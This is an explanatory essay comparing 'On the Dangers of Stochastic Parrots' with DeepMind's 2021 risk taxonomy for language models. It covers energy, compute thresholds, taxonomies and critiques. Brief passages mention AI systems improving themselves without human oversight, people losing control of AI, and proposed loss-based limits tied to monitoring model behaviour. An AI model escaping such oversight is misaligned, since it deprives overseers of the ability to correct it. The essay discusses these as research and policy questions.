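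The reasoning is still sound, because a model is trained once but uses energy on every request. Operation will have used more energy than training once the number of requests exceeds the training energy divided by the energy per request. If each request to GPT-3 took one watt-hour, a round number chosen only for illustration, this would happen after about 1.3 billion requests, or 13 days for a service that handled 100 million a day.

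A model that takes more energy to train may be less wasteful overall if it takes less energy to run. In an example from Patterson and colleagues, training takes 10% of the total energy and operation takes 90%. A developer who doubled the energy for training but cut operating energy by 20% would reduce the total from 100 units to 92. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also notes that operation may use far more energy than training in the long run, and that a model with an energy-intensive training run may then be the better choice. The two papers therefore differ here more in emphasis than in substance.

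Weidinger and colleagues also doubt that efficiency will reduce total energy use, because more efficient training may encourage developers to train more or larger models. This would be an instance of Jevons' paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases demand for it. In the 2022 version, they add that indirect effects, such as emissions from products that use the models and changes in people's behaviour, will probably matter more than direct ones and be harder to measure.

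### Size after 2021

Developers have since learned to train models much more efficiently, but they still build larger ones. According to Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the training computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of about 216 in three years.

In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported his comments in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, but still considered computation an important foundation of AI research.

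Those models are smaller than outsiders had assumed, but they are still large. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, so a model just under Anthropic's figure could have used some 300 times as much. The word "most" also allows for exceptions, and in the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may well have exceeded 10²⁶. Efficiency has let developers get more out of each operation, but they still use a great many and have not turned away from scale as Bender and colleagues wanted.

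Greater efficiency has also made size less useful as a basis for regulation. McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations could miss capable models, and that Anthropic had recommended 10²⁵ for large developers since June. McCandlish also wanted regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research. Openness has improved less than efficiency. Laboratories usually keep their training computation secret for competitive reasons, although Bender and colleagues, and later Patterson and colleagues, had asked researchers to report it.

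Some laboratory leaders now discuss limits more explicitly than either paper did in 2021. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. They would not pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models' behaviour well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing the company's own loss curve, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, including that it doesn't capture what a model learns from reinforcement learning. Kaplan wants to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight, a danger that neither paper covered.

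## How have others read the two papers together?

Few people have compared the two papers directly. Later writers tend to use Stochastic Parrots when they argue about what language models are, and the DeepMind taxonomy when they need a list of risks to start from. Early press coverage also treated the papers separately. Tech Brew's *DeepMind releases trio of papers on large language models* (2021) called language models the year's most hotly debated AI tool, but didn't mention Stochastic Parrots, which had prompted much of the debate.

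### Early contact between the two groups

The closest thing to a comparison in 2021 was an April VentureBeat article about a different DeepMind paper, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues. They warned that a language model could cause unintended harm because its developers had chosen the wrong training data or training process. VentureBeat presented this as the latest of several warnings, and Stochastic Parrots as the best known. It also noted that Google had made some researchers take their names off a paper that DeepMind's researchers were now citing. Kenton and colleagues also wrote about "value lock-in" and about models that explain how to avoid taxes, and both ideas reappeared in the December report, which Kenton co-wrote.

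On 8 July 2021 the Alan Turing Institute held an online event on Bender and colleagues' paper. Bender gave the talk, and Kenton then joined a panel with Anjali Mazumder and Ann Copestake. According to an outline of the video, the discussion moved on to "Companies vs academia" and "Are stochastic parrots agents". The outline doesn't attribute remarks to anyone, and there seems to be no published transcript of what Kenton said.

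Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who also co-wrote the DeepMind report, were due to discuss the ethics of language models at a public event on 7 December, the day before the report's release. The Centre for Technomoral Futures' announcement, *When Artificial Intelligence Speaks*, opened with the parrot comparison and asked whether the "silicon 'parrots'" could be tamed. Like the DeepMind report, the question assumes that people will keep building them. The organisers had decided not to record the conversation.

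### Citations and later taxonomies

Researchers who cite both lines of work usually treat them as support for the same point. Weidinger and colleagues did this when they listed Stochastic Parrots with Kenton's paper and two others, without saying how the four differ. In DeepMind's announcement, Rae and colleagues grouped Stochastic Parrots with the emissions study by Patterson and colleagues. They didn't mention any disagreement between the two, although Patterson and colleagues had corrected one of the figures that Bender and colleagues relied on. A more recent example is *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a study of the harms that news media emphasise. It cites two papers led by Weidinger and a paper on evaluating AI's social impact that Margaret Mitchell co-wrote.

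Writers who draw a contrast tend to set the DeepMind taxonomy against another taxonomy. *Not My Voice!* (2024), a study of harms from programs that generate speech, compares it with one that Renee Shelby and colleagues published in 2023. Shelby and colleagues list the ways algorithms harm people, while Weidinger and colleagues, on this reading, emphasise harms from users' interaction with a model. That reading is too narrow, because surveillance, job losses and pollution can hurt people who never use a model, but it identifies a difference in viewpoint. Bender and colleagues' approach is closer to Shelby's, since they often start from the people harmed and ask how the harm reached them. In the 2024 lecture on the social effects of language technology, Bender presented Shelby's taxonomy and several others, but not Weidinger's.

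The DeepMind taxonomy has probably had its widest influence through the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks that Peter Slattery and colleagues gathered from existing publications. In *The AI risk repository* (2024), they explain that they chose its 2022 version as a provisional set of categories because it and its related papers were among the most cited in their review, it shared categories with other taxonomies, and Weidinger and colleagues had updated it over several publications. These are sensible reasons for choosing a starting point, though they are better evidence that the taxonomy is popular than that it divides harms in the best way. Slattery and colleagues used its descriptions to code the risks, then revised the categories in several rounds.

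The MIT version has seven areas. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling and addiction, calls Weidinger's work seminal and says the additional area mainly covers what might happen after AI reaches general, human-level abilities, such as people losing control of it. Weidinger and colleagues had left out such distant risks.

Researchers still compare new taxonomies with MIT's. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) does so with a taxonomy drawn from Reddit discussions. That taxonomy fully covers over-reliance and unsafe use, partly covers cyberattacks and weapons, and does not cover environmental harm, which Bender and colleagues discuss first. People who describe their own trouble with AI may have little reason to mention a flood in another country. A taxonomy built from users' comments, however many, could therefore miss the injustice that Bender and colleagues wanted readers to notice.

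### Is size the wrong target?

In January 2021, before the DeepMind report existed, the language-processing researcher Yoav Goldberg published a short critique, *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots* (Goldberg, 2021). He endorsed most of the paper but argued that none of its concerns was really about size. A small model can also waste energy, learn from bad text and repeat the prejudices in it. Some designs reuse the same parameters in several layers, which makes the model smaller without reducing the computation needed to run it. Goldberg worried that a public debate about size would persuade people that small models were safe.

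Gebru replied on social media that "size" included the amount of training data. Goldberg answered that the paper shows only that a large dataset may still be poor, and gives no reason to think a large, high-quality dataset would be worse than a small one.

Goldberg has the better case on energy, as Patterson and colleagues' figures later showed, but Goldberg's objection on data goes too far. Bender and colleagues define size in their opening paragraph as parameters and training data together, and they argue that the larger a dataset is, the harder it is to know what it contains. A small team can read a few thousand documents but not 570 GB of them. A commenter on Goldberg's piece, signed Mark, added that size makes a model harder to study. Researchers need several specialised processors to run the largest models, but they could investigate one with 100 parameters by brute force.

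The objection is weaker against the DeepMind report, because Weidinger and colleagues state that several of their risks also apply to smaller models, though they don't say which. They attribute models' ability to guess private traits partly to "advanced inference capabilities", which suggests that a weaker model would pose less of this risk. Stereotypes come largely from the training text, so a smaller model trained on the same text could still repeat them. Someone choosing between a large model and a small one would have to consider each risk separately.

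### Whose values?

Goldberg's other complaint was about the politics of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", whose outlook Goldberg called North American and left-leaning. On Goldberg's reading, Bender and colleagues want models to reflect the world as they think it should be, and never acknowledge the alternative of a model that reflects language as people use it. A model that has never seen a slur cannot recognise one, so it would make a poor filter for abuse. Historians who study a society through its writings need a model that preserves its prejudices, and a novelist may want a character to swear.

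Several readers disputed this interpretation. One pointed out that Bender and colleagues never propose the fixes Goldberg attacks, and that some of the group had made similar objections to such fixes in earlier work. Goldberg later added that the passage could be read as advice about what to watch for, in which case the disagreement mostly disappears. That reading better fits the rest of the paper, which objects to crude lists of banned words. Mark sided with Bender, who considers web text a skewed sample of how people use language. If so, leaving the data unchanged is also a choice about whose language to represent.

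Another commenter thought it unfair to demand that critics declare their politics when researchers who assume that bigger is better never have to declare theirs. The complaint is reasonable, but it leaves open Goldberg's question about who decides which words are harmful.

Weidinger and colleagues share Bender and colleagues' concern about phrases such as "women doctors", but they also acknowledge the debate that Goldberg found missing from "Stochastic Parrots". They note that people disagree about what makes speech toxic, that settling such disagreements is a political problem, and that any standard may need updating as norms change. They want a broad range of people to help set the thresholds, but they offer no procedure for reaching agreement.

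### Benefits and meaning

The DeepMind report is more open than "Stochastic Parrots" to the charge that it considers risks but not benefits. Michael Lissack made a similar charge against Bender and colleagues in *The Slodderwetenschap (Sloppy Science) of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), though he credited them with raising the question of how to trade risks against benefits and with reminding readers that the way a model's output is presented to the public can cause harm. Bender and colleagues do discuss at least one benefit at some length, captions for deaf people. Weidinger and colleagues say they see "tremendous potential" in language models but leave benefits to separate work, so a developer can use their list to find problems but not to decide whether a product is worth having.

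More recently, Gyges argued in *Polly Wants a Better Argument* that Stochastic Parrots should have been at least two papers, one raising valid concerns about how people train and use AI, and another making the mistaken claim that models work without reference to meaning. The DeepMind report resembles the first. Leaked addresses, automated scams and emissions are harmful whether or not a model understands anything. Even the report's account of false statements mostly holds without the argument about meaning.

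A note by the software designer Andy Matuschak on Weidinger and colleagues' report suggests what its longer list of harms added. He found its treatment of misuse and economic disruption fairly light, but noted that exploiting users' trust and inferring sensitive information were harms new to him.

### Did DeepMind's interests shape the report?

*Brainrot* uses risk taxonomies to examine which dangers company-led AI initiatives and the technical literature have covered, and finds that they have neglected threats to people's mental health and ability to think for themselves. On this view, a company can influence research without censoring anything, by paying for work on some harms and not others.

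The scope of the DeepMind report fits that pattern. The harms outside it, such as poor conditions for annotators and emissions from training, mostly arise before anyone uses a model, and the surest way to avoid some of them is to train less. Many of the harms within it can be addressed with filters, restricted access or a better interface while the company keeps developing models. Weidinger and colleagues also describe the report as a collaboration within their own organisation, and they thank Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Jack Rae, who led the work on Gopher, among others, for comments.

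There are good reasons for doubt. Weidinger and colleagues say openly what they leave out and refer readers to critics who cover those subjects, including Bender and colleagues, whom they cite throughout. They also assign much of the responsibility to developers, and warn against "agency washing", in which people blame a humanlike system for its actions and overlook the company that made it. They write that some applications, such as certain surveillance tools, may be harmful because they work well, and that people should question whether to build them at all. The report also mentions addictive applications and excessive use, so companies that later neglected these harms could not blame the taxonomy for omitting them.

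Stochastic Parrots, which Google researchers co-wrote, shows that people inside a company can write a severe critique of its products. But Google then tried to stop them from publishing it under their names. If companies block the papers they like least, the published papers will make their research look more independent than it is. DeepMind's position probably affected which topics the report covered more than what Weidinger and colleagues wrote about them. Confirming this would take evidence of what they considered and dropped, which the published text doesn't provide.

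### The authors' later work

Weidinger's later papers are about measuring harms. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), which Weidinger led, proposes testing at three levels. For misinformation, researchers would first check whether a model's answers are true, which is all a standard test of factual accuracy covers. They would then study whether people believe the answers, and finally trace how false claims spread through society.

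The clearest sign of convergence is a 2025 paper by Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, including Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote Stochastic Parrots. In *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems*, they argue that fixed benchmarks reveal too little about how products behave in use. They cite a count showing that by December 2023 fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations considered how people interact with it. They want developers to monitor products after release and use what they learn to improve earlier tests, as medical regulators do. For example, reports of heart inflammation after Covid vaccination led to a warning and a change in dosing for young men.

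Such a system would be expensive. One run of a broad Stanford benchmark on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees and used 20,000 hours of processor time, whereas a researcher could run older tests on a laptop in a few hours. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues therefore ask for investment in shared tools and institutions. Bender and colleagues had also criticised the field's fixation on leaderboards. They wanted researchers to reconsider their direction, whereas the 2025 paper is about testing products already in wide use.

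Bender has moved further from that approach. In slides for a 2022 talk on Stochastic Parrots, Bender judged that documentation and public awareness of the risks had improved somewhat, but that development had not slowed and companies had not toned down their claims. The slides list Gopher among the models that had appeared since 2021 but don't discuss DeepMind's risk report. In a 2024 lecture, Bender recommended small systems built for a particular purpose. Bender also acknowledged there that documentation, the remedy Stochastic Parrots had emphasised, probably won't help with assistants that companies present as female or with classifiers that expose people's identities.

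In a talk to doctors, Bender said there are "almost no appropriate use cases" for language models. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues would assess suitability product by product, and they note that people already use these systems in medicine, among other settings. Bender also proposed criteria for judging medical uses, so the two sides disagree partly about how many products would pass.

According to AInauten News' *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on "Stochastic Parrots"* (2026), Bender told IEEE Spectrum that the parrot comparison was never a label for all AI, only for large language models that generate synthetic text. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, rejects AI as a category, arguing that the term does not refer to a coherent set of technologies. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues take "generative AI systems" as their subject and look for methods that could apply across them.
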